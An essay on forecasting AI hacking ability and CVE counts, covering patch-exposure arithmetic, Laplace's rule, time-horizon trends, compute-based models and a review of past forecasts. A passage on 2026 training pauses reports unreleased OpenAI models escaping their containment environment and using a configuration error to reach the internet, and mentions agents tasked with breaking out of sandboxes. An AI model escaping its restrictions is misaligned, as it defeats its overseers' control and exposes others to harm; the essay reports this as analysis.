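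Suppose a software maker patches ten flaws a year, and attackers take 30 days to turn each patch into an exploit. A customer who updates within 3 days is safe from those exploits. A customer who takes 60 days is exposed to each flaw for 30 days, or 300 flaw-days a year. If AI then doubles the number of patches and cuts the attackers' time to 4 days, the first customer is still safe from these exploits, but the second is exposed to each of 20 flaws for 56 days, or 1,120 flaw-days a year. That is nearly four times the earlier exposure, although attackers won't use most of those flaws.

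If attackers already knew about the flaws or would soon have found them, the additional patches help both customers, though the slow one waits longer for the benefit. If nobody else would have found the flaws for years, the search makes the slow customer less safe, at least until it installs the update.

People who find flaws can decide how long to keep the details private, but it is hard to choose a period that suits everyone. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, will publish details 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not the maker has fixed it. Zorz (2026), in *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*, reports that the period will shrink to 30 days in 2028. A shorter deadline gives makers a reason to fix flaws faster, which helps customers whose software updates automatically. It doesn't help a hospital with a machine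 that nobody can patch, and attackers may learn about the flaw two months sooner.

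## How far a past trend supports a forecast

Step 3 of the argument is that trends of this kind usually persist. Part of this is nearly certain, because the best result so far on a fixed test can't fall when a worse model comes out. If KnowBe4 meant this when it predicted that AI is "only going to get better", the prediction is almost sure to come true. But it would also come true if AI improved by 1% a decade, so it isn't very informative without a rate of improvement.

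Records also rise when nothing is improving. Suppose ten equally able models come out one after another, and their scores differ only by luck. The first sets a record automatically, the second has a one-in-two chance of beating it, the third has a one-in-three chance of beating both, and so on. On average they will set 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10, or about 2.9 records. Luck could easily explain a few new records set by small margins, but it can't explain growth as large and regular as that in hacking time horizons.

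A record can also stop rising because a model has reached the test's maximum score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, so later models cannot score higher, even if they are more capable.

The best AI may not be one that most people can use. OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the company then abandoned the planned release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. Developers can also withdraw a model or make it refuse hacking requests, so the ability available to an ordinary attacker or defender can fall even though the highest ability demonstrated so far does not. Open-weight models are an exception, since nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

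### Laplace's rule

In the 18th century the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a simple formula for turning a record into a probability. Suppose something has happened s times in n trials, and beforehand we considered every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. The chance that it will happen next time is then

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

If each of ten releases improved on the one before, the probability that the next will improve is 11/12, or 92%. If it does, the probability for the following release rises to 12/13, then to 13/14, and so on with each further improvement. The probability that all of the next ten will improve is therefore 11/12 × 12/13 × … × 20/21 = 11/21, or 52%.

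More generally, after n successes in a row the chance of m more is (n + 1) / (n + m + 1). An unbroken run therefore has a roughly even chance of doubling in length, however long it already is. These odds seem a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing else, but people who say that AI will keep improving usually mean that the odds are much higher.

The formula requires trials that are independent and have the same chance of success, and AI releases meet neither condition. Companies choose what to release, and a model that does no better than its predecessor may never come out, so the run of improvements partly reflects which models get released. Companies also choose how often to release. If they had split the same progress into twenty smaller steps, the formula would give a 21/22 (95%) chance that the next release is an improvement, even though the final model would be no better.

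Successive models also improve for shared reasons, such as faster chips, larger budgets and the training methods behind reasoning models. If ten improvements all came from one new method, they may be closer to one success than to ten, and one success in one trial gives a probability of only 2/3. But while the method still has room to improve, the probability that the next release succeeds may be higher than 92%. Once the method stops producing gains, several companies' progress may slow at the same time.

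### Choosing the comparison

A base rate also requires a reference class, the set of past cases to count. Any case belongs to many classes, which can give very different base rates. Statisticians call the difficulty of choosing among them the reference-class problem. AI hacking could belong to at least four classes.

Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, held for decades, which suggests that exponential growth can last a long time. Chess programs kept improving long after one beat the world champion in 1997, which suggests that progress need not stop at human ability. But chess has a ceiling, perfect play, and the best programs now mostly draw with one another from the normal starting position. Fuzzing suggests diminishing returns, since each additional flaw can take twice as much computing as the last. Benchmark scores usually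 rise slowly, then quickly, and then level off near 100%.

Forecasters can always find a class of past cases that supports the forecast they already favour, so they should have some other reason for choosing it. The best reason is that the past cases share a cause with the new one and involve the same kind of quantity. By that standard, chess is a decent comparison for exploit development, because in both a program can check whether an attempt worked. Fuzzing is a better comparison for how many flaws people will find in code that doesn't change, and hardware is a better one for how much computing a dollar will buy. None of these is much of a guide to how many attacks will succeed, which also depends on victims and criminals.

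The unit used to measure a trend matters as much as the class. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that benchmarks can rank models but can't show how many times better one is than another. For example, Mythos Preview produced about ten times as many intended exploits as Claude Opus 4.6 on ExploitGym, but about ninety times as many in the Firefox experiment. Mythos ranks higher on both tests, but neither ratio measures how much better it is overall.

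Time horizons are easier to interpret, but the shape of their trend still depends on the scale. In METR's formula, a model's ability is the logarithm of its time horizon, so if horizons double every five months, ability rises by the same amount every five months. Both "explosive growth" and "steady progress" may therefore be accurate descriptions of the same results.

### How quickly forecasts go wrong

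After choosing a class, a forecaster can test how well its past trends would have predicted what came next. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) did this for the costs of technologies ranging from transistors to beer. Of the 66 technologies they began with, 53 had become cheaper by a statistically significant amount. That is a base rate of 80% for improvement of some kind, though the sample includes only technologies with good records.

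The exceptions included coal and nuclear power. After adjusting for inflation, coal cost about what it had in 1890. Nuclear power and solar panels both appeared in the 1950s, but the cost of nuclear electricity then rose two- or threefold while the price of solar panels fell by a factor of about 2,330. Someone forecasting energy costs in 1960 would have had little basis for treating the two differently.

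Farmer and Lafond treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock. Later years don't cancel the shock, so one unusually good or bad year shifts the whole future path. If s is the typical size of a yearly shock, t is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend, the average squared error of a forecast is

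s² × (t + t²/m)

The first term comes from the t future shocks, each of which adds s². The second comes from error in the estimated trend. Past shocks give the estimated yearly change a mean squared error of s²/m, and the forecast adds the same error t times, which multiplies the squared error by t².

With five years of data, the typical forecast error is 1.1s (√1.2 × s) one year ahead and 3.2s (√10 × s) five years ahead. These figures assume that the forecaster knows s. If the forecaster has to estimate s from the same five years, the typical errors rise to about 1.5 and 4.5 times that estimate.

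The size of the error depends on how erratic the technology is. For transistors, s was 0.24, so even with s known, the typical error after five years would be a factor of about 2. The trend was a twelvefold fall in cost over five years, so any fall from 6-fold to 26-fold would be ordinary. For DNA sequencing, s was 0.83. The trend was a 67-fold fall over the same length of time, but anything from 5-fold to 900-fold would be ordinary.

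Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on past data. Starting from each possible year in their records, they used the five latest yearly changes to forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, then compared the 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs. Once they allowed for the tendency of good years to follow good years, the errors grew about as the theory predicted. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting useless.

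These tests cover only the 53 technologies that improved over their whole record. Farmer and Lafond report that the basic results don't depend much on which data they include, but a forecaster partway through a trend can't know whether the technology will end up among the 53 or the 13 left out.

In Farmer and Lafond's study, technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. This is worrying for AI forecasts because AISI's February estimate of the hacking trend, a doubling every 4.7 months, is more than twice as fast as the improvement in DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in the study. If the pattern held at that speed, s would be about 1.4, and an ordinary shock would multiply or divide a single year's result by four. This is a reason for caution rather than an estimate, because the hacking trend is far outside the range of the data and the study measured costs, not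 hacking ability.

AISI's fit begins in late 2024, so it also had much less than five years of data. With only one year of data, the typical error two years ahead is 2.4s, compared with 1.7s with five years, and two-thirds of the squared error comes from misestimating the trend.

### Two years at the wrong rate

AISI's own estimates show how much such a mistake could change a forecast. AISI estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon at 16 minutes. The table extends that figure using four doubling times: the November 2025 one of 8 months, the February 2026 one of 4.7 months, and the longest and shortest that AISI got by leaving out one model at a time.

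| Doubling time | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 45 minutes | 2.1 hours | 6 hours |
| 5.0 months | 84 minutes | 7.4 hours | 39 hours |
| 4.7 months | 94 minutes | 9.2 hours | 54 hours |
| 4.1 months | 2 hours | 15.4 hours | 117 hours |

AISI made the 8-month and 4.7-month estimates only three months apart. The forecasts based on them differ by a factor of two after one year, about four after two years and nine after three years. Even the narrower range of 4.1 to 5.0 months gives forecasts that differ by a factor of three after three years.

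AISI describes its exponential curve as neither a prediction nor a fixed law. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded even the faster trend, and progress on software tasks has also outpaced forecasts. Cotra made a forecast for the end of 2026 and within two months thought it was much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

### Why a slowdown is hard to see coming

Many things that grow exponentially at first later level off, tracing an S-curve. In the simplest version, the growth rate shrinks in proportion to how much of the ceiling the quantity has already reached:

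growth rate = initial rate × (1 − size / ceiling)

A logistic curve grows only 5% more slowly than an exponential when it is at 5% of its ceiling, and half as fast when it is at half its ceiling.

Suppose some measure of AI ability is at 5% of its ceiling and its current growth rate would double it every 4.7 months. If it follows an S-curve, going from 5% to 10% takes 4.8 months, three or four days longer than under exponential growth. Doubling to 20% then takes 5.2 months, to 40% takes 6.3, and to 80% takes 11.5. AISI's estimates of the doubling time varied from 4.1 to 5.0 months depending on which model it left out, so it couldn't have detected the slowdown in the first doubling and would have struggled to detect it in the second.

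A forecast that extended the exponential would stay fairly accurate for a year. After 19 months, the forecast would be 82% of the ceiling, but the measure would have reached only 50%. A year later, the forecast would be nearly five times the ceiling, and the measure would be at 87% of it.

In December 2026, AISI wrote that there was "currently no evidence" that the acceleration in hacking ability would slow, The Jakarta Post reported. This rules out a slowdown that is already large, but not one that starts within a year or two, because there would also be no such evidence early in an S-curve.

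The curve also doesn't show where its ceiling is. A test score has an obvious maximum, and so does the number of flaws in a program that nobody changes, but the length of task a model can complete does not. When one method reaches its limit, another can start a new S-curve on top of the old one, and a series of these can look like one long exponential.

Reasoning models may have started such a curve. *metr time horizons now 10x year*, a post written after METR's January 2026 update, says that *METR*'s software horizon was growing about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year by the time of the post. It attributes the increase to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is trained to repeat what worked. Developers initially used little of their computing for this, so they could increase that amount much faster than their total computing. If total computing grows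 fourfold in a year while the share used for reinforcement learning rises tenfold, the computing used for reinforcement learning grows 40-fold. Once that share can't rise much further, computing for reinforcement learning grows only as fast as the total.

The post therefore expected a slower pace to return in 2026 or 2027. If a second-hand account is right, that hadn't happened by November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's latest update has the horizon doubling about every 3.6 months, which is still tenfold a year. The post's explanation could be correct even if its timing is wrong, since it didn't specify exactly when the extra growth would end.

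### Computing power and money

A forecast is more convincing if it is based on what causes the trend. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model in which the main cause is compute, the amount of computing that developers use for training and experiments.

More compute helps in two ways. Developers can train a model for longer or make it larger, and they can run more experiments, which lead to better training methods. A slowdown in compute therefore reduces both kinds of progress. If compute and the time horizon have each grown at a steady rate, the model implies that the two growth rates are proportional:

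future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth / past compute growth)

Growth here is measured on a logarithmic scale, so halving compute growth doubles the time horizon's doubling time. If the same relation held for AISI's hacking tasks, the doubling time would rise from 4.7 to 9.4 months, and the 16-minute horizon would grow to about 1.6 hours after two years instead of 9.2 hours.

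Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developers used much the same methods but different amounts of compute. A tenfold increase in training compute lengthened the horizon by a factor of about 2.8. This factor was roughly constant over a 10,000-fold range of compute, with some levelling off at the top. They consider the evidence limited because it comes from only two families.

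They then used OpenAI's projection of its computing budget, in which growth slows from about 2028. If the old trend continued, a model would be able to complete month-long software tasks half the time by 2029. With slower compute growth, it would reach that point in 2033, four years later. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years, because models reach that milestone later and more of the progress towards it falls in the slow period. If the levelling off in the test was real, the delays would be longer still.

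Growth in compute might slow because a company can't indefinitely increase its spending much faster than the world economy grows. A company that spent $10 billion this year and tripled its spending annually would be spending $810 billion four years from now. Better chips reduce how fast spending has to grow, and revenue from AI can pay for some of it, but neither removes the limit.

One weakness of the model is that it starts from a steady doubling of METR's horizon every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while METR's results since late 2024 imply a doubling about every four months. Unless compute growth sped up by a similar amount, something else must have contributed to the faster doubling. Candidates include more efficient use of the same compute and the increase in reinforcement learning.

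### AI that helps to build AI

AI could also speed up its own progress by doing research. Whitfill and colleagues exclude the possibility that it could do this without more compute, because in their model experiments, rather than labour, limit progress. They say the model no longer applies if that stops being true.

The assumption that AI will keep improving at its past rate may be becoming false. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, describes METR's investigation of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own better successors.) METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for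 most of the increase.

The estimate uses Epoch's index of general ability, so it doesn't directly measure hacking ability. Much of the speedup appears only when unreleased models are included. Someone looking only at public models could reasonably see one jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise the old pace. Unfortunately, Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published version, and a forecaster would need that analysis most.

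AISI's leaders warned the British prime minister on 30 November that automated research could greatly speed up AI progress in 2027. Inc. Russia reports that the average OpenAI researcher now oversees almost six eight-hour workdays' worth of work by AI agents each day, up from about half a workday's worth at the beginning of the year. This doesn't mean research has increased twelvefold, because agents may produce a lot of work that nobody needs. AISI's leaders said they didn't know when or how much progress would speed up. They thought it could be held back by shortages of computing power and new training data, and by AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results.

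If the growth rate doubled, so that the doubling time fell to 2.35 months, the 16-minute horizon would grow to about 316 hours in two years. If the growth rate halved, the horizon would grow to 94 minutes in the same period. We can't tell from the trend alone which is more likely, and the recent doubling time may already include part of the speedup.

### The training pauses of 2026

Developers can also pause training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused some of its frontier training in August 2026 and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped the closed environment meant to contain it. In September, another research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI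 resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

A short pause delays the trend without changing its slope. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, losing 11 days leaves the horizon about 5% shorter than it would have been, so the two-year figure falls from 9.2 hours to 8.7. Halving compute growth, as considered earlier, lowers it to about an hour and a half. By the start of December AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra and found it much faster than GPT-6 Astra on the Zero Energy range, so the pauses hadn't stopped progress.

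The two pauses may matter more for what they show about later pauses. Both followed incidents in which a model got out of its restrictions, and models that are better at hacking will presumably be better at escaping them. Growth in hacking ability could therefore cause pauses that interrupt that growth. OpenAI also tightened its security and blocked internet access before it resumed, and permanent restrictions of this kind could slow every later training run a little. But a company that fears its competitors won't stop has a strong reason to keep its pauses short.

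Pausing training also doesn't stop the search for vulnerabilities, because people can keep running existing models. During part of the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they found several previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could let attackers run their own code. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying mistake in February without realising it was a security flaw, but they hadn't released a new version. Even a pause of several years might leave plenty of such flaws for existing models to find.

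### How much to trust the line

There is a good case for extending the trend with some confidence. Results on AISI's private hacking tasks, Lyptus's hacking tasks and METR's software tasks all suggest that the time horizon has doubled every four to six months since 2024. The main causes are fairly well understood, and most of them should continue over the next year or so, since companies plan their computing budgets well in advance. AI's help with research could make up for a slowdown elsewhere.

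Agreement between the series is weaker evidence than it seems, however. If each of three trends had an independent 20% chance of breaking, the chance that all three would break would be less than 1%. If they all depend on the same budgets and training methods, it could be close to 20%. The same problem affects forecasts of other technologies. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared two ways of forecasting costs, one based on time and the other on cumulative production. The two methods usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts, so a forecaster who checked one against the other would have gained false confidence.

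Naam argues against relying on benchmark trends in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, because benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. He writes that the length of real research tasks AI could complete 80% of the time at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either METR's trend or a well-known forecast implied. This evidence covers only four months at one company, and research differs from hacking. His objection is weak for exploit development, because a program can tell whether an exploit worked, but stronger for intrusion, where the agent may have to decide which files are worth stealing or whether somebody has noticed it.

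The trend is also getting harder to track. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also describes these capabilities in its full title as "getting harder to measure". AISI's hacking tasks had already become so easy that they gave only a very uncertain time horizon for Mythos Preview. If a trend ends while nobody can measure it, forecasters may keep extending the old line for some time.

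These objections hardly affect the forecast that the best models will be better at hacking in a year. Laplace's rule already gives a 92% chance of one further improvement. The objections matter more for forecasts of how fast models will improve. Over one year, the doubling times in AISI's estimates give horizons of 45 minutes to 2 hours, and a planner could prepare for that whole range. Over three years, they give horizons of 6 to 117 hours, without accounting for slower spending or for AI that speeds up its own development.

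## How earlier forecasts turned out

People have been forecasting automated hacking for at least ten years, so we can now check some of their forecasts. Some were too early and others too cautious.

### A contest between machines

In August 2016 DARPA held the Cyber Grand Challenge, a hacking contest between seven systems that worked without human help. Each had to find flaws in unfamiliar programs, patch its own copies and attack its rivals' copies. The winner, Mayhem, came from a company led by David Brumley, who later helped create ExploitBench. Mike Walker, who ran the contest for DARPA, was confident that the contest would speed the end of attackers' inherent advantage.

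Walker gave no date, so his forecast can't strictly be wrong. But anyone who took the contest to mean that machines would soon replace human hackers was years too early. The programs were written for the contest and ran on a simplified operating system that allowed only seven kinds of request to the kernel, compared with hundreds in Linux. Mayhem played against human teams at the DEF CON hacking conference later that week and finished last. Eight years later, when Big Sleep found its flaw in SQLite, AI agents were only beginning to carry out whole searches.

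Success in an artificial setting can come long before the same success on real software. The delay seems to have been much shorter recently, since AI agents broke into real organisations in the same year they first completed AISI's simulated attacks.

### Schneier's bet

Schneier wrote *Machine Learning Will Transform How We Detect Software Vulnerabilities* in 2018, before language models could write useful programs. He saw "every reason" to expect machine learning to get better at finding flaws, and "some reason" to expect it to become very good eventually. He gave no probabilities, but said he would bet that in "a decade or so" developers' tools would fix flaws before release and people would look back on vulnerabilities as a thing of the past.

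His forecast about ability came true. He based it on the task. Checking code line by line is tedious work that suits a computer, so he didn't need to know which kind of machine learning would succeed.

The bet isn't due until about 2028, but that date looks too early. The CVE catalogue gained more than 100,000 entries in 2026. A peak now would fit the rise and fall that Schneier has since predicted, but to meet the bet's date, the number of new entries would have to fall almost to zero within about two years.

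Schneier also warned of a dangerous period in between, when people would first use the new tools on existing software. This would give attackers "hundreds if not thousands" of flaws to exploit, many of them in devices that nobody can patch. People did start by using the tools on existing software, but defenders have had most of the known benefit so far. One reason is that Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview to only about 50 partner organisations, according to NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026). In his essay, Schneier didn't consider that a developer might hold a tool back from attackers. Attackers may still gain the advantage he warned of, since open-weight models have nearly caught up with Mythos Preview at developing exploits.

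### "Almost certainly"

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre attaches probabilities to its forecasts. British intelligence analysts use a standard scale on which "almost certain" means at least 95% and "highly likely" means 80–90%. In January 2024 the NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years. In May 2025 it made several further judgements about the period to 2027:

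| NCSC judgement, May 2025 | Stated probability | Evidence by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will make parts of an intrusion more effective and efficient | at least 95% | True of exploit development |
| AI will shorten the time from disclosure to exploitation | at least 95% | Shorter by some measures, not all |
| AI tools will give more kinds of attackers access to AI-enabled intrusion | 80–90% | Probably true, given open-weight models |
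| AI will increase the volume and impact of intrusions | 80–90% | Unclear |

The first judgement was very safe, because it would be true if AI helped with just one part of an intrusion. The second was riskier. *NCSC sounds warning over AI threat to critical national infrastructure* (Say, 2025) reported that the NCSC thought the time had already shrunk to days. VulnCheck's median was much longer, but it fell in the first half of 2026 and has fallen further since the summer, according to *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Clubic, 2026). VulnCheck's figures for attacks on or before the day of publication don't show the same speedup.

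The judgement about volume is the hardest to score because it concerns AI's effect on the number of intrusions, which can also rise or fall for other reasons. The number itself is uncertain too. Italy's cybersecurity agency recorded 246% more confirmed incidents in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, but Digitalic's *ACN punta il dito contro AI* (2026) reports that the agency attributed much of the increase to a new legal duty to report incidents.

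Counts of exploited flaws have risen more clearly. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions to the list kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, by 27 November, 45% more than the 224 it gives for 2025. VulnCheck had added 1,363 flaws to its broader list by mid-November, compared with 884 in all of 2025. It had added only about 500 by the end of June, so the pace has more than doubled since then if the figures are comparable. The November total may include flaws that attackers first used in earlier years.

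The NCSC was more confident in 2024 than in 2025 that AI would increase the volume of attacks, although AI had improved in the meantime. The earlier forecast covered cyber attacks in general, and the later one covered intrusions. The 2024 forecast ran to January 2026, and Mandiant concluded that AI had not yet directly caused breaches in 2025. If AI did increase the volume of attacks by then, it probably did so in ways that are hard to see, such as by helping criminals write convincing emails.

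### Forecasting the CVE count

Yearly forecasts of CVE entries are much easier to score, because they give a number that can later be checked against the catalogue. The best known come from FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams.

*Vulnerability Forecasting* (Leverett, Rhode and Wedgbury, 2020) explains how such forecasts work. (Éireann Leverett now leads FIRST's forecasting team.) Forecasters fit statistical models to past counts of published entries, then extend the pattern. They also count the CVE numbers that organisations have reserved but not yet published. The median entry is published 51 days after its number is reserved, so a growing queue suggests that more entries are coming.

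A year's total is easier to forecast than a month's because busy and quiet periods partly cancel out. Leverett and colleagues could predict the total a year ahead to within 3% on average. They also found sudden steps in the yearly counts around 2005 and 2017, and a smaller one around 2014. Those three steps make up one in six of the yearly changes from 2002 to 2020. A model that is very accurate in ordinary years can still fail badly in a year with a sudden step.

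FIRST's 2025 forecast had an average error of 7.48%. For 2026, FIRST (2026) used a new model that was designed to represent the range of possible outcomes and accounted for the step change around 2017. On 11 February it published a median forecast of 59,427 entries, with a 90% interval of 30,012 to 117,673. It called 70,000 to 100,000 entries "entirely possible".

*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVE entries by 13 November, while the tracking site CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning. VulnCheck's count was already 69% above FIRST's median forecast for the year, with seven weeks left.

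The total was still inside the interval, but the interval was wide, from about half the median to about twice the median. If the forecast follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, it implied about a 10% chance of a total above 100,000, so a total that high would be surprising but wouldn't prove the forecast wrong.

VulnCheck's count may exceed the forecast interval's upper bound of 117,673 by the end of the year. To stay below it, the count could grow by only about 360 entries a day after 13 November. The US National Vulnerability Database received nearly 17,500 entries in October, or more than 560 a day, according to International Business Times Australia's *'Patchpocalypse'* (2026). At that pace, VulnCheck's count would end the year near 127,000, well above the interval.

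Forecasters revised their figures during the year, but the count overtook those too:

| Forecast made | Predicted total for 2026 | Count that passed it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 59,427 | more than 67,000 by mid-September |
| May | 65,632 | more than 67,000 by mid-September |
| September | 96,000 | 97,664 to 100,222 by mid-November |

The May figure is from Gamblin, who works with Leverett on FIRST's forecasts. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) takes its "roughly 66,000" from it, which some readers may mistake for the original forecast. The September figure comes from ITPro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026). It was close to the result of extending the year's average pace so far, about 7,900 entries a month. But Google had already counted 10,740 in August alone, as Infosecurity Magazine reported, and extending August's pace would have given nearly 105,000.

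Gamblin's method shows why such forecasts can fall behind. He used exponential smoothing, which at its simplest updates an estimate like this:

new estimate = a × latest count + (1 − a) × old estimate

Suppose a is 0.3 and the count has long been 5,000 a month. If it jumps to 10,000 and stays there, the estimate rises to 6,500 after one month, 7,550 after two and about 8,300 after three, still 17% too low. More elaborate versions also follow a trend and catch up faster, but they can't predict a change that hasn't yet affected the counts. Gamblin's revised model predicted 5,784 entries for October, about a third of the number the National Vulnerability Database received.

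He expected AI searches to become important in the second half of the year, but the model used only past counts, so that expectation didn't affect its forecast. The main risk he mentioned was that the total might be lower than predicted, because counts from the organisations behind the early rise might level off.

### AI or bookkeeping?

Early in the year, the count exceeded the forecast largely because of how organisations register flaws, and the size of the gap depends on which forecast we use. Gamblin put the January to April count at 46% above forecast, using a baseline of 43,757 for the year rather than FIRST's announced median of 59,427. About 32% of his baseline fell in those four months. The same share of FIRST's median is about 18,800 entries, and the actual count of 20,293 was only 8% above that.

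FIRST may have combined results from two models. It describes its medians of 51,018 for 2027 and 53,289 for 2028 as "continued growth", but both are lower than its median for 2026. They would be consistent with growth from 43,757.

Entries from GitHub, which hosts software projects, rose from 785 in the first four months of 2025 to 4,313 in the same months of 2026. Much of the increase came from a campaign to give CVE numbers to flaws that GitHub had already listed in its own database. Entries from VulnCheck, which assigns numbers to flaws that no other organisation has claimed, rose from 26 to 837. Their combined increase of 4,339 entries is about two-thirds of the excess over Gamblin's baseline, though he attributes the excess "almost entirely" to them.

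The same explanation doesn't work well after April. Gamblin's revised forecast already assumed that GitHub and VulnCheck would keep publishing at their new pace. It predicted about 45,000 entries from all sources between May and December, but about 80,000 had appeared by mid-November. GitHub and VulnCheck would have had to publish about 35,000 more than he expected to account for the difference, unless other organisations began similar campaigns.

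Software makers were also fixing many more flaws in their own products. NDTV reports 3,686 security fixes in Chrome's desktop updates from January to October, compared with 270 in all of 2025. Microsoft's fixes rose from 1,209 to 4,265 and Oracle's from 1,379 to 3,561. If every fix had its own CVE entry, these three increases, which total almost 8,700, would account for about a sixth of the growth in entries since 2025. Makers can change how they count fixes, but that seems unlikely to explain a nearly fourteenfold increase in Chrome.

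Josh Bressers of VulnCheck thinks AI searches are behind "a majority of what we're seeing", but the direct counts are far lower. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with only 442 CVEs, about half a percent of the year's total. The 2,290 entries that credited any AI system in the first ten months would explain only about 6% of the excess over FIRST's median forecast. Most entries don't name the tool used, so AI could account for anywhere from a small part of the excess to nearly all of it. The timing and the makers' own figures suggest that AI accounted for most of the excess after April.

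Next year's count may be even harder to interpret, because CISA wants the catalogue to move from a "growth era" to a "quality era", with more complete and reliable records. Stricter standards could lower the number of entries without making software safer.

### Direction, rate, date and consequence

Forecasters have done best at predicting direction. Schneier, the NCSC, FIRST and Gamblin all expected AI to improve or the number of known flaws to grow, and both happened. These forecasts were useful, but direction was also the easiest thing to predict. The CVE count had usually risen each year before AI contributed much, so a good forecast of another rise didn't require any knowledge of AI.

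Rates have been much harder to forecast, and the recent errors were mostly underestimates. The CVE count exceeded three forecasts in one year. AISI's trends for hacking ability and Cotra's forecast were also too slow. FIRST's good result in 2025 shows that forecasts of a rate can work in an ordinary year, but nobody knew beforehand that 2026 would be unusual.

Some forecasts have put the change too early and others too late. The enthusiasm of 2016 was premature, and Schneier's forecast of a decade probably was too. Ptacek did much better in March 2026, when he expected a sudden change within months. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview eight days after his essay, and by October the monthly number of new CVEs had roughly tripled since March. But his task was much easier than Schneier's, because he was forecasting only months ahead and agents were already finding serious flaws. His prediction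 that banks and hospitals would lose the protection of scarce expertise has not yet been confirmed.

Forecasts about the consequences for attacks have the weakest record, partly because forecasters seldom say what they would count. Gamblin came closest, predicting that fewer than 1% of the new GitHub and VulnCheck entries would need immediate action. He concluded that "volume does not equal burden". VulnCheck finds that the share of all flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%. But if the number of flaws doubles and that share stays the same, the number of exploited flaws doubles too, so defenders can have more work even when the percentage is low.

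There are also fewer independent cases than forecasts. The same surge in 2026 exceeded all three CVE forecasts, so they are closer to one failure than to three. That surge also made Ptacek look right. People tend to remember striking successes, so the forecasts on record may also be more accurate than the ones nobody recorded.

A few correct forecasts aren't enough to tell a very good forecaster from a fairly good one. Someone who is right 95% of the time has an 86% chance of getting three independent forecasts right, while someone who is right 70% of the time has a 34% chance. Three successes therefore favour the better forecaster by only 2.5 to 1. If a single event decided all three, the ratio is less than 1.4 to 1.
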